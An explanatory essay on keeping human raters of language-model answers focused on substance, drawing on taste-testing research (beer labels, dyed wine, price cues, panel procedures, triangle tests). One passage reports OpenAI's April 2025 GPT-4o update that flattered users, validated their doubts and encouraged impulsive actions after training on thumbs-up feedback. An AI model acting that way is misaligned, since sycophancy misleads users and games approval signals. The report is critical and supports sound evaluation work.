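# Keeping human raters of model outputs focused on substance rather than surface cues

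## Surface cues, human ratings and the two kinds of tasting test

Most questions people ask a language model have no single correct wording for an answer, so developers and researchers ask human raters to judge the answers. These raters may be crowdworkers, ordinary users, trained annotators or experts. Their judgements help determine public rankings of models and which versions a company releases, and developers also train new models on them. But raters respond to how an answer looks and sounds as well as to whether it is right. Colours, labels and prices influence tasters in the same way, and researchers in sensory analysis, the discipline of judging food and drink with human panels, have worked for decades on ways to deal with the problem.

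Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900 in the Gregorian calendar. One model correctly answers 28 and explains in two sentences that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Another model wrongly answers 29. Its response runs to 250 words under a bold heading, sets out a leap-year rule in bullet points, divides 1900 by 4, cites an almanac and says the result is beyond doubt. A rater who remembers the rule about centuries, or takes half a minute to look it up, will mark the long answer down. A rater with forty more answers to get through may not look it up, and can then judge only by the length, layout, tone and cited source.

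Those are surface cues, features that a rater can notice without checking the content. Substance is whatever the evaluator wants to measure, usually correctness, completeness, faithfulness to sources or usefulness for the task. Which features count as substance therefore depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the user had asked for a table, the table would be part of the substance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

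### How people rate answers

On the simplest rating form, the rater gives one verdict on one answer, either a yes or no or a number on a scale. On a longer form, the rater scores the answer separately on several criteria, which vary with the task. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* and found that human evaluations of dialogue systems typically assess engagingness and appropriateness, while those of summaries increasingly cover factual truth and omissions. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

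No form of human rating dominates. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. They found binary judgements in 26%, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales (labelled steps, such as "poor" to "excellent") in 22% and numeric scales in 21%.

Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quoted two food researchers who called the scoring scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples would shrink as soon as a third, better sample joined them. Pairwise comparison doesn't need a scale, since the rater only has to choose between two samples. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave much the same reason for using it on their public voting site, where they had too many voters to hold everyone to one grading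 rubric.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

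To turn such votes into a ranking, analysts use the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each language model one strength score. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the strengths. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 votes in 100. Software estimates all the strengths together by finding the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Leaderboards then convert the strengths to a scale with larger numbers. On the leaderboard that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes, a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, so the difference of 1 in this example becomes about 174 points.

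The plain model uses only which two models met in a vote and which one won. A win for being correct therefore counts the same as a win for being long. The score is also purely relative, so if both models had said 29 days, one of them could still have won. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) similarly distinguished selecting the best model from establishing how good that model is. They thought most evaluation practice served only to select the best model.

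Companies also use ratings internally, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two such uses. Before a release, the company gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It has also used the thumbs data as a reward signal in training, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that users approved.

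Human evaluation is common in published research but becoming less so. Yang and colleagues found it in 51% of text-generation papers in 2020 and 43% in 2025, while the share using a language model as the judge rose from almost nothing to 46%. Human raters remain important because researchers check automatic judges against their judgements, when they check them at all (16% of the 2025 papers did). If human raters favour long answers, an automatic judge with the same bias will pass the check more easily.

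Studies that use human raters are typically small. Among the papers that gave the numbers, Mei and colleagues found a median of three raters and 170 rated samples, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. About half described the guidelines that raters received. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025 and found that authors usually reported how they recruited annotators (90%) but seldom whether they trained them (19%). Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. Some authors surely trained their raters without reporting it, but readers of those papers can't tell whether anyone warned the raters about length or layout.

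### Analytical and hedonic tests

The Bradley–Terry model came out of taste testing. A German mathematician, Ernst Zermelo, had proposed the same formula for chess in 1929, but Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest in the method to sensory difference testing. One example in his 1952 paper with Milton Terry concerned roast pork from hogs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. When Bradley and Terry pooled the votes, the diets looked nearly equal, which hid the disagreement between the judges.

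Whether that disagreement is a problem depends on what the test is for. Sensory analysts distinguish analytical tests, which describe what a sample is like, from hedonic tests, which measure how much people like it. If the pork test was hedonic, the judges had different tastes, and the useful finding is that there are two kinds of customer. If the judges were supposed to report which roast was saltier, at least one of them needed more training.

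Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls matching the test to its purpose the "central dogma" of the field. His sample form for an analytical test of peanut butter has nineteen scales, from colour and visible oil to bitterness and the coating left in the mouth, but none for how much the taster enjoyed it. A trained panel of 8 to 12 people fills in such a form, and Lawless compares its members to measuring instruments. A hedonic test goes to 100 or more ordinary consumers of the product, who rate it on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". Analysts do not ask the trained panel what it likes, because people selected and trained for their palates no longer represent customers. They are equally wary of asking consumers for technical descriptions, because consumers have not been taught what the terms mean.

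The same division determines how to treat style in a model's answer. When the question is what users like, a friendly tone or a clear layout counts as part of the answer, just as colour is part of a drink, and an evaluator who removes it is testing a different product. But style can distort a rating of whether the answer is correct. A user might sincerely prefer the long answer about February 1900, which would be a valid hedonic result but not evidence that the answer is right.

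Evaluators can go wrong by collecting one kind of evidence and interpreting it as the other. Chatbot Arena comes close to a large hedonic test, because its untrained voters bring their own prompts and decide for themselves what "A is better" means. Yet people widely cite its leaderboard as a measure of general model quality. A small research study with three raters has far too few to represent users' tastes, so it makes sense only as an analytical test. Analytical tests depend on rater training, which four papers in five do not mention. Food science's panel sizes don't necessarily apply to text, where one expert may be able to settle whether an answer is correct. But a team that cannot say which kind of test it is running has no basis for deciding how many raters it needs or whom to recruit.

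Length and formatting can still be useful. In the February example, leaving out the rule about centuries would have made the short answer shorter but worse, because the reader needs the rule to check the number. Numbered steps help a person who is following instructions with both hands busy. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the site's rankings by adding measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model. They acknowledged that a statistical correction for length can take away credit a model earned, because working through a reasoning problem step by step makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The controls are therefore meant to show an evaluator how much style and substance each contributed to a rating, and how much style ought to count is a separate decision.

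### Noise, shared bias and the halo effect

Raters' random mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button when tired, cancel out over many raters because some favour response A and others favour response B. A bigger sample doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, because it pushes their ratings in the same direction.

Suppose two models are equally accurate, but model A writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes for that reason alone. With 100 votes, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, and a careful analyst would hesitate to call a winner. With 10,000 votes, the margin shrinks to one point, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a secure lead of about 70 rating points. The lead reflects a real preference among voters, but it is false as a finding about accuracy, and the extra 9,900 votes only make that false finding look more certain.

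Agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shared bias either. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes of Arena's visitors agreed well with experts' judgements, which is good evidence that the visitors weren't careless. But visitors and experts would also agree if both favoured longer answers. An analyst can't rely on a poor fit in the vote model to reveal the bias, either. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well, and where it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. A steady advantage from length may not affect the fit at all, because the regression can absorb it into the strength scores of the language models that write longer answers.

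Something similar happened to OpenAI in April 2025, with agreeableness instead of length. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small-scale test seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and within three days the company had begun to withdraw it. OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Adding more users to the test would hardly have helped, because it measured whether users liked the model, and by OpenAI's account they did.

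A surface cue can produce a shared bias through the halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one salient feature, influences the ratings of other features. Suppose a rater finds the long answer about February well organised and gives it five out of five for clarity. The next item on the form is accuracy. The rater hasn't checked the date, but gives the answer a four because it has made a good impression. An evaluator therefore can't remove the influence of surface cues just by adding a separate box for correctness. Lawless similarly questions how well consumers can tell a food's appearance, flavour and texture apart when they score them separately.

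A halo is not inevitable, and it is easy to diagnose one where none exists. Gehrmann and colleagues cite Yvette Graham's 2015 reanalysis of summaries that people had scored for language quality and for coverage of the source. The two sets of scores had almost no correlation, so those raters evidently judged the two qualities separately. Summaries still needed good language to achieve high coverage, however, so a link between two scores can also reflect a real link between two qualities. A high correlation between "clear" and "accurate" on a rating form may come from a halo, or from models that write clearly when they have the facts right. To tell which, an evaluator has to change how an answer looks without changing its accuracy, and check whether the accuracy score changes.

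## Tasting experiments that change only the label, the price or the colour

Since the 1960s, food and marketing researchers have served tasters the same drink twice, changing only the brand on the bottle, the stated price or the colour. If tasters consistently rate one glass above the other, the difference must come from what they saw or heard.

### Brand names on beer

In a 1964 experiment, Allison and Uhl had people rate five well-known brands of beer with and without labels. The drinkers generally could not tell the brands apart without labels, and their ratings of the same beers changed when the labels were on. Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences people perceived between the brands came mainly from the breweries' marketing.

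Uhl later criticised the method because the drinkers had scored one beer at a time, and people can miss differences that way that they would notice when tasting two beers side by side. Uhl and Mauser (1979), in *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, therefore had 240 students compare pairs drawn from nine brands sold in British Columbia. Each student tasted three pairs with labels and three without, and believed that the unlabelled beers were new products. For every pair, the student chose the better beer and said which had more of each of eight characteristics. The labels changed the judgements of strength, lightness, body and how filling the beer was. They had no statistically significant effect on judgements of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness, or on which beer the students preferred.

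The stable preferences, which Uhl and Mauser took as a sign that drinkers can tell brands apart by taste, would also appear if students chose more or less at random in both conditions. Their better evidence is that the unlabelled beers still fell into roughly the same two groups, lighter and stronger, with only two of the nine brands switching groups. One of the two was Olympia, an American beer that seemed heavier without its label. Many Canadians thought of American beer as light, so the label probably made Olympia seem lighter.

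A more recent experiment, *Probably not the best lager in the world*, addressed a different worry, that people praise a famous brand because it sounds like the right answer. Young consumers valued three lagers blind and then again with the bottles in view, and the procedure gave them a reason to state what each beer was really worth to them. They seemed unable to pick out their favourite in the blind round, and seeing the bottles still changed their valuations.

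### White wine dyed red

A taster could in principle disregard a brand name, because it is outside the drink, but colour is harder to set aside. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*, began by analysing thousands of published and private tasting notes. They found that wine professionals describe the smell of red wine mostly by naming dark objects and that of white wine by naming pale ones. One French critic used honey and lemon only for white wine, and cherry and raspberry mostly for red.

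They then ran an experiment with 54 oenology students at the University of Bordeaux. In the first session, each student smelled and tasted a white Bordeaux and a red one, listed words for their odours, and noted which wine had more of each odour. A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, along with two glasses of the same white wine, one of them dyed red with a grape pigment. The students generally described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red rather than those they had used for the white.

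The result depends on the dye having no smell of its own. To check this, Morrot and colleagues gave 50 other people six tests each, using opaque glasses under red light, which sensory panels often use to mask colour. In each test, the person had to find the odd one out of three glasses. They got 120 of 300 right, where guessing would give about 100. Morrot and colleagues treated this as no significant difference, but guessing alone would produce a score that high less than one time in a hundred. The dye may therefore have been perceptible, but only faintly, since 120 is the score to expect if people noticed something in one test out of ten and guessed in the rest.

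A bigger problem is that the students had to assign every word to one of the two glasses. Both held the same wine, so no answer was correct, and even a slight leaning towards the red-looking glass could have led students to assign blackcurrant, cherry and pepper all to it. The experiment shows which way colour pushes a judgement, but not how strongly anyone smelled blackcurrant. *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (2022) also criticised the forced choice, and its tasters rated a white wine instead.

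Masset and Raub (2023), in *The impact of wine tasters' expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay*, cite two studies with mixed results on whether experts resist false colouring better than novices. In one, experts identified disguised red wines better than social drinkers did, although the colouring still affected them. In the other, which used white wine dyed to look like rosé, the colour seemed to influence experts more than novices. Experts know more about what a wine's colour usually indicates, so a false colour can mislead them more.

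### Prices, true and false

Expensive wine might taste better, in which case a high price would only direct attention to a real difference. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, using 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted wines from a set of 523, priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. They rated each wine they tasted as bad, okay, good or great, and neither they nor the people pouring knew which wine was which.

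Untrained drinkers liked the expensive wines slightly less. For a wine costing ten times as much as another, the statistical model predicted a rating 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. For the 12% or so of tasters with some wine training, it predicted a rating 7 points higher, although this estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Price explained very little of the variation in either group's ratings. These comparisons are between different wines, so they don't measure the effect of seeing a price. But they make it unlikely that untrained drinkers prefer wines with high price tags because such wines generally taste better to them.

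In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008), twenty people sipped wine in a brain scanner. They believed every wine was different, but some were the same wine presented at two prices. A $45 wine, for example, appeared once at its true price and once as a $5 wine. People rated the same wine as more pleasant at the higher price, but their ratings of how intense it tasted did not change.

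Twenty people is a small sample, and drinking wine through a tube in a scanner is unusual. Later experiments tested the effect again. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the scanner task with 30 people and compared the ratings with a blind tasting a week later. Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, used no false prices. He poured two glasses from identical bottles, one in plain view with its real label and price tag and the other hidden in a paper bag, and asked 53 people which wine they liked better. They could not call it a tie, and none of them asked whether the wines were the same.

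The largest of the three took place at a public open night at the University of Basel. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021) gave 140 visitors six small glasses each, containing three Italian reds whose real prices were 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs. Each visitor tasted every wine once with a price and once without, in random order. Some visitors saw the cheapest wine marked at 40 francs, or the most expensive marked at 16.

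| Experiment | Effect of a high price | Effect of a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, 30 tasters | At €18, 0.18 points above the blind rating of 5.03, which could be chance | At €3, 0.83 points below the blind rating |
| Goldstein, 53 tasters | 59% of 18 people chose the visible $50 bottle, which could be chance | 26% of 35 people chose the visible $5 bottle |
| Werner and colleagues, 140 tasters | The cheap wine became more pleasant at four times its price | The expensive wine was no less pleasant at a quarter of its price |

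All three studies found that price can change how much people like a wine. In the first two, a low price reduced liking more than a high price increased it, while in Basel only the high price had an effect. One possible reason is that Goldstein's tasters, who usually spent around $15 on a bottle, may have taken $5 as a warning, whereas 16 francs is not alarmingly cheap. The Basel result needs some caution because true prices made no difference to pleasantness there, and Werner and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

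Masset and Raub reported larger shifts in three experiments, each with 24 to 34 hospitality students. In the first, students scored three wines blind and then learned that a well-known guide had given them between 93 and 97 points. Masset and Raub then served two of the wines again without telling the students. Nobody recognised them, and their average scores rose by about 11 and 13 points out of 100. But no group tasted all five glasses without hearing the guide's scores, so some of the rise may have come from the order of serving or from the alcohol. In another experiment, students rated the same red higher when it was poured from a €150 Barolo bottle than from a €40 Ghemme bottle. The Barolo always came last, so order or alcohol may explain some of this difference too. Students who considered themselves good tasters changed their ratings more than the others did.

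A cue seems to affect ratings of the qualities that people associate with it. People expect an expensive wine to be pleasant but not necessarily intense, and price didn't change intensity ratings in Basel or in the 2008 scanner study. Descriptive judgements aren't always safer than judgements of liking, though. Labels changed how strong a beer seemed, and dye changed how a wine smelled, since people associate a red colour with dark fruit. If the same holds for text, a long list of citations should raise ratings of accuracy more than ratings of friendliness, and an evaluator can't protect the accuracy score just by defining accuracy more narrowly.

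### Vinegar in the beer, before and after the first sip

A label could affect a rating in two ways. It might change the experience, so that the wine really is more enjoyable at $45. Or it might change only the report, because the taster doesn't want to look ignorant or assumes the experimenter expects a certain answer. Baba Shiv, who co-wrote the 2008 scanner study, favoured the first explanation. He told Stanford News (2008) that price "is changing people's experiences with a product".

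Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, separated the two by varying when people learned an unappetising fact. Pub patrons tasted an ordinary beer and "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar, and said which they preferred. One group never learned about the vinegar, a second learned about it before tasting, and a third learned about it after tasting but before giving a preference.

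About 60% of the people who never learned about the vinegar preferred the beer that contained it. Far fewer did among those who knew before tasting. Among those who found out after drinking, the preference dropped only slightly, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew* describes that effect as not significant. Both informed groups knew about the vinegar when they answered, so their answers should have been alike if knowing had changed only what people were willing to say. Most of the effect therefore happened during the tasting, or at least depended on having the information by then.

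Expecting the vinegar may not have changed how the beer tasted, however. Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, pointed out that people who expected it may have swallowed quickly to avoid the flavour, or paid less attention to it. The second explanation fits the affective expectation model, in which people who expect something to be good or bad save effort by not examining it closely. Williams also objected to the beers' names. All three groups knew before drinking that one beer was a familiar commercial brand and the other was "MIT brew", and some patrons thought poorly of the commercial one. An intriguing name may have helped the vinegar beer in the two groups that didn't yet know what was in it.

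In a pilot for his own experiment, Williams found that many people blurted out which sample they preferred before he asked. If tasters decide that quickly, information given later may fail to sway them only because they have already made up their minds. That would still be useful to anyone designing an evaluation, but it would be weaker evidence about perception.

Williams then repeated the experiment at a free lemonade stand near Boston, serving regular and slightly diluted lemonade under the same plain name. Among the 75 people who stated a preference, the diluted sample was chosen by 50% of those never told about the dilution, 54% of those told before tasting and 60% of those told afterwards. None of the differences was significant, but groups of about 25 could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points, so this is weak evidence against the pub result. Extra water is also less off-putting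 than vinegar, and may have appealed to joggers on a hot day.

In *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, Almenberg and Dreber (2012) applied the same timing design to wine prices. According to Werner and colleagues' summary, seeing a high price before tasting raised women's ratings but not men's. In the lemonade experiment, by contrast, men's choices resembled those in the pub, though only five men were in the group that found out afterwards. These opposite patterns suggest that the sex differences are mostly noise. The evidence for the timing effect comes mainly from the pub experiment, with partial support from the wine experiment.

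Brain imaging is another way to look for a change in experience. McClure and colleagues used it with cola in 2004 and found, according to Goldstein and colleagues, that a drink tasted better to people when it was labelled as their favourite brand than when it had no label. In the 2008 wine study, a higher stated price increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region associated with pleasure. Schmidt and colleagues found that activity in the brain's valuation system accounted for part of the effect of price on pleasantness.

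These scans make it hard to believe that people were just being polite. They don't show that the flavour changed, because the valuation system also responds to winning money, and some of its activity may have been pleasure at drinking something expensive. Schmidt and colleagues saw stronger responses to high prices in the brain's primary taste area, but also in areas for language, movement and vision.

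None of these experiments asked tasters to ignore the label, so they don't directly test whether such an instruction works, but they do give a reason to doubt it. A taster who is only being polite still has an honest first impression and could report it if asked. A taster who enjoyed the wine more because of its price, or drank the beer quickly because of the vinegar, has no unaffected impression to report and could only guess how much to adjust their rating. Withholding the information until the judgement is complete, as Chatbot Arena does with its models' names, avoids this problem.

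### From identical drinks to different answers

Pouring the same drink twice proves that the label caused the difference, but it also means that a slight pull from the label can decide every choice, because nothing else separates the glasses. Real samples differ, and those differences also affect the choice. In Masset and Raub's second experiment, half the students saw the guide ratings and prices of two different wines swapped. The false information changed how the wines ranked, but it did not completely erase the difference between them. A figure such as Goldstein's 26% is therefore a poor guide to how often a label would make people choose the worse of two unequal products.

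It can also be reasonable to use a label. Antonio Rangel, who also worked on the 2008 scanner study, argued in Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* that a single sip is a noisy measurement, so it makes sense for the brain to combine it with other evidence. The argument works only if the cue predicts what matters. According to *Wine psychology*, customers in one Oxford wine shop paid an average of £1 more for every 8 extra grams of glass in the bottle, so weight was a fair guide to price, but price was no guide to what the untrained drinkers in the blind tastings would enjoy. When a rating is meant to establish whether an answer is correct, a rater who trusts a cited almanac is likewise relying on a cue instead of checking the answer.

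Raters of text have a large advantage over tasters because they can check facts that don't depend on anyone's enjoyment. A rater can look up whether 1900 was a leap year, while a taster who doubts a price tag has only their own palate to consult. This should weaken the pull of surface cues, but only among raters who check. If the affective expectation model is right, an answer that looks authoritative makes checking less likely. The tasting experiments can't show how often that happens.

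Tasting experiments do suggest a way to measure what people would say without any substance to judge. At a science festival in southern Italy, Di Cosola, Petrontino and colleagues gave one group of visitors information and wine, another only wine, and a third only information (*Information Drives Sensory Perception and Willingness-to-Pay for Partially Dealcoholized Wine*, 2026). An evaluation team could copy the third condition by showing raters an answer's layout, length and list of sources with the text blurred. If their scores came close to those of raters who had read the answer, the raters who read it might not be relying much on the content.

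A team can hide an author's name until the rater has finished reading, much as Lee and colleagues held back any mention of the vinegar. It can't hide length, layout or tone this way because they are part of the answer itself, as the red dye was part of the sample. To test their influence, the team has to produce a second version of the answer that differs only in style.

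## How sensory panels control bias and check their own assessors

Suppose a food company wants to know how salty three versions of a tomato soup taste, each made with a different amount of salt. The saltiest version is also slightly darker. Tasters may score it as saltier because it looks stronger, and asking them to ignore the colour is unlikely to be enough. A sensory laboratory therefore controls what its assessors see and know, and later checks whether their scores are consistent.

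The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and ASTM, an American standards body, publish procedures for sensory tests. *Laboratory methods for sensory analysis of food* (Poste, Mackie and colleagues, 1991) names the errors that tasters commonly make and gives a precaution against each. It is a book of instructions, written partly for small companies, and leaves the theory to other textbooks. The evidence for the precautions varies a good deal.

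### Choosing and training the assessors

The panel leader, who runs the tests, begins by screening volunteers, often from the company's own staff. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), the current standard on selecting and training assessors, includes tests of colour vision, taste, smell and the ability to describe a sensation. Poste and colleagues advised testing two or three times as many people as the panel needs, with the kind of food they will judge. They saw little use in measuring the weakest solution of salt or sugar that a person can detect, because that sensitivity may be unrelated to the ability to notice differences in real food. Someone who judges soup well may judge cheese badly, so they recommended choosing a new panel for each product.

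The panel leader leaves out anyone who worked on the new recipe, because they know what the company hopes to find. Poste and colleagues wrote that panelists "usually find what they expect to find", and called this expectation error.

The panel then agrees on a vocabulary. *Sensory analysis* (Issanchou, 2025) describes a procedure in which each assessor tastes a wide range of samples alone and writes down as many descriptive words as possible. The assessors compare their lists, and the leader asks them to drop words about liking, encourages them to remove synonyms, and helps them clarify terms such as "creamy", which could refer to texture or aroma. Assessors at New Belgium Brewing learn to say "isoamyl acetate" instead of "banana" because a banana's smell changes as it ripens (Ervin, 2023, *What is Sensory Evaluation?*).

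Without an agreed vocabulary, two assessors could taste the same thing and score it differently because they understood a word differently. The vocabulary also has to be complete, since assessors who notice a difference that the form doesn't cover may report it on another scale, an error known as dumping.

Next, the assessors learn what the numbers mean by tasting calibration references, which are samples of known intensity. On a universal intensity scale that Lawless describes, a 2% sugar solution is one example of an intensity of 2. For the soup panel, the leader might fix several points on the scale with broths of known salt content. These references should reduce central tendency error, in which assessors avoid the extremes of the scale and score too close to the middle. They should also help with the "rubber yardstick" problem, in which a sample's score depends on the other samples on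 the tray.

The experiment in *Feedback calibration* compared two ways of teaching wine panels to use the scales. The targets were an experienced panel's earlier scores for 20 commercial red wines. After giving 16 novices 20 hours of the same training, the researchers randomly split them into two panels. One panel saw computerised feedback immediately, in the booth, while the other had a conventional debriefing at the end of each session. In *Applying enhanced descriptive sensory analysis training* (2007), Compusense, the company behind the method, reported that panels with such feedback need fewer sessions to become as accurate and precise as well-trained conventional panels. But both groups received training, so the experiment can't show how much better either was than an untrained panel. "Accurate" also meant close to the scores of an earlier panel, which could itself have been biased.

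Assessors may improve without sharper senses. *Effect of product knowledge on profiling performance comparing various sensory laboratories* compared five existing panels and found that specific knowledge of a product, gained in quality control, helped people tell samples apart more than broad tasting experience did. The researchers took this as support for the idea that assessors mainly learn words and where to direct their attention. A comparison of five panels with different histories can't settle the question, but raters of text could also learn where to direct their attention.

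### Serving the soup

An assessor in the soup test might receive cups marked 357, 812 and 946. People tend to associate "A" or "1" with the best sample, so the leader picks three-digit codes at random and changes them when serving the same soups again. The assessors also hear as little as possible about the purpose of the test. The experiments with beer labels and wine prices are good evidence for withholding brands and prices, but they don't show that three digits work better than a single letter.

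The leader also varies the serving order. Issanchou reports that assessors rate a coffee served first as less acidic, astringent and floral but more bitter and burnt, so no single correction could remove this effect. A slightly sweet drink also seems less sweet after a very sweet one, which sensory scientists call a contrast effect.

With four samples, the leader can serve four assessors in the orders ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. Each sample then appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would also balance the positions, but B would come directly after A three times. Balancing spreads the influence of order evenly over the samples, so that none gains an advantage in the panel's average, although order can still influence an individual assessor.

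Each assessor tastes alone in a booth, usually with a hatch to the kitchen. This prevents what Poste and colleagues called the suggestion effect, in which one person's reaction influences another's. The reason is partly statistical, since twelve assessors who all follow the first to speak provide little more information than that one person. The panel keeps discussion for training sessions, when everyone sits around a table.

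Booths don't prevent a halo effect within one person's ratings. Poste and colleagues noted that panelists often rate a dry piece of meat as tougher than they would if judging tenderness alone. They recommended judging one characteristic at a time when resources allow. Otherwise, the leader can shuffle the order of the scales on the form, because assessors tend to give similar scores on neighbouring scales.

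### Masking the colour

An assessor who wants to judge correctly whether two peach halves are equally sweet may look for clues in their size, colour or firmness. Poste and colleagues called this stimulus error. To prevent it, laboratories dice or purée samples so that they look alike, and hide colours with dyes, dark containers or coloured light.

Opaque glasses have good experimental support. Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, asked 29 New Zealand wine experts to smell a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and choose two words for each. The experts then smelled a series of wines, including the Chardonnay dyed red, and rated each on all four words. They rated the dyed wine lower on the words they had chosen for the Chardonnay when it was in a clear glass than when it was in a black one, so seeing the red colour had misled them. The type of glass made no difference to those ratings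 for the undyed Chardonnay or the Pinot Noir. Opaque glasses therefore reduced the influence of a false colour without obviously harming the other judgements. Parr and colleagues found no such benefit among 23 social drinkers, who had great difficulty with the task in either kind of glass.

Coloured light has worked less well. Poste and colleagues wrote that it had "not been particularly effective", because differences in hue or depth of colour were still noticeable, and some of their panelists felt claustrophobic under it. It can also change how a sample tastes. In *Influence of visual masking technique on the assessment of 2 red wines* (Ross, Bohlscheid and Weller, 2008), ten trained assessors found a Syrah spicier under red light than under white. Among 80 consumers, red light made the wines seem more astringent, and blue glasses made people like the flavour more.

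The trained panel's shift in spiciness was significant for only one of the two wines, and an uneven shift can distort comparisons between samples. In an experiment by Oberfeld (2009) that changed only the room's lighting, wine buyers at a winery thought a Riesling tasted better under blue or red light than under green or white light. Laboratories still use coloured light. For example, Nofima, a Norwegian food research institute with a permanent panel of ten assessors, has red, green and blue lights in its booths. A laboratory that masks its samples needs to check how the mask itself affects the scores.

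### The triangle test

Before measuring how salty the soups are, the company may want to know whether anyone can tell two of them apart. In a triangle test, each assessor gets three coded cups, two of one soup and one of another, and picks the odd one out. Assessors who aren't sure have to guess, and a guess is right one time in three. Morrot and colleagues used this test to check whether people could detect their red dye without seeing it.

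With 30 assessors, guessing produces 10 correct picks on average. It often produces 11 or 12, so the company needs a threshold that guessing seldom reaches. The probability of exactly k correct guesses is

P(k) = C(30, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(30 − k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 assessors. Adding these probabilities shows that guessing gives 14 or more correct picks about 9% of the time and 15 or more about 4.3% of the time. At the 5% level, the company therefore needs 15, the figure in FAO's *Triangle Test for Difference*, a table of thresholds from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. With only 12 assessors, the threshold is 8.

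If a quarter of the assessors taste a difference and the others guess, then on average fifteen picks will be correct, 7.5 from tasting the difference and 7.5 from luck. So half the panel can pick correctly when only a quarter tasted a difference.

A panel that falls short of the threshold hasn't shown that the soups taste the same. If each assessor has a one in four chance of noticing the difference, the expected score is 15, but the panel will score 14 or less about 43% of the time. Lawless calls a failure to find a difference weak evidence, since the testing may have been careless or the panel too small. Large food companies typically use 40 to 80 people, and use the bigger panels for tests meant to show that two products are equivalent.

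Serving order also matters, because people who can't taste a difference tend to choose the middle cup. The leader uses all six possible orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB) five times each. The odd soup is in the middle in only two of the six, so a panel that always chose the middle cup would score 10 out of 30, the score expected from guessing. If the odd soup were always in the middle, that panel would score 30.

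### Checking the assessors

Trained panels also undergo tests. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the standard on panel performance, covers three abilities. Discrimination is telling products apart. Repeatability is giving similar scores to the same product under the same conditions. Agreement is finding the same differences between products as other assessors do.

The leader measures all three by serving each soup more than once under different codes. Suppose four assessors taste each soup twice and score its saltiness from 0 to 15, and the leader knows that soup A contains the least salt and soup C the most.

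| Assessor | Soup A | Soup B | Soup C | F ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 8, 7 | 11, 12 | 49.3 | Passes |
| 2 | 7, 8 | 8, 7 | 8, 8 | 0.5 | Fails discrimination |
| 3 | 2, 8 | 4, 11 | 8, 15 | 1.0 | Fails repeatability |
| 4 | 12, 11 | 7, 8 | 5, 4 | 49.3 | Fails agreement |

The F ratio, from analysis of variance, here divides the variance between soups by the variance between two tastings of the same soup. For Assessor 1, these variances are 24.7 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 49.3. An assessor who couldn't tell these soups apart would have less than a 5% chance of getting a ratio above about 9.6.

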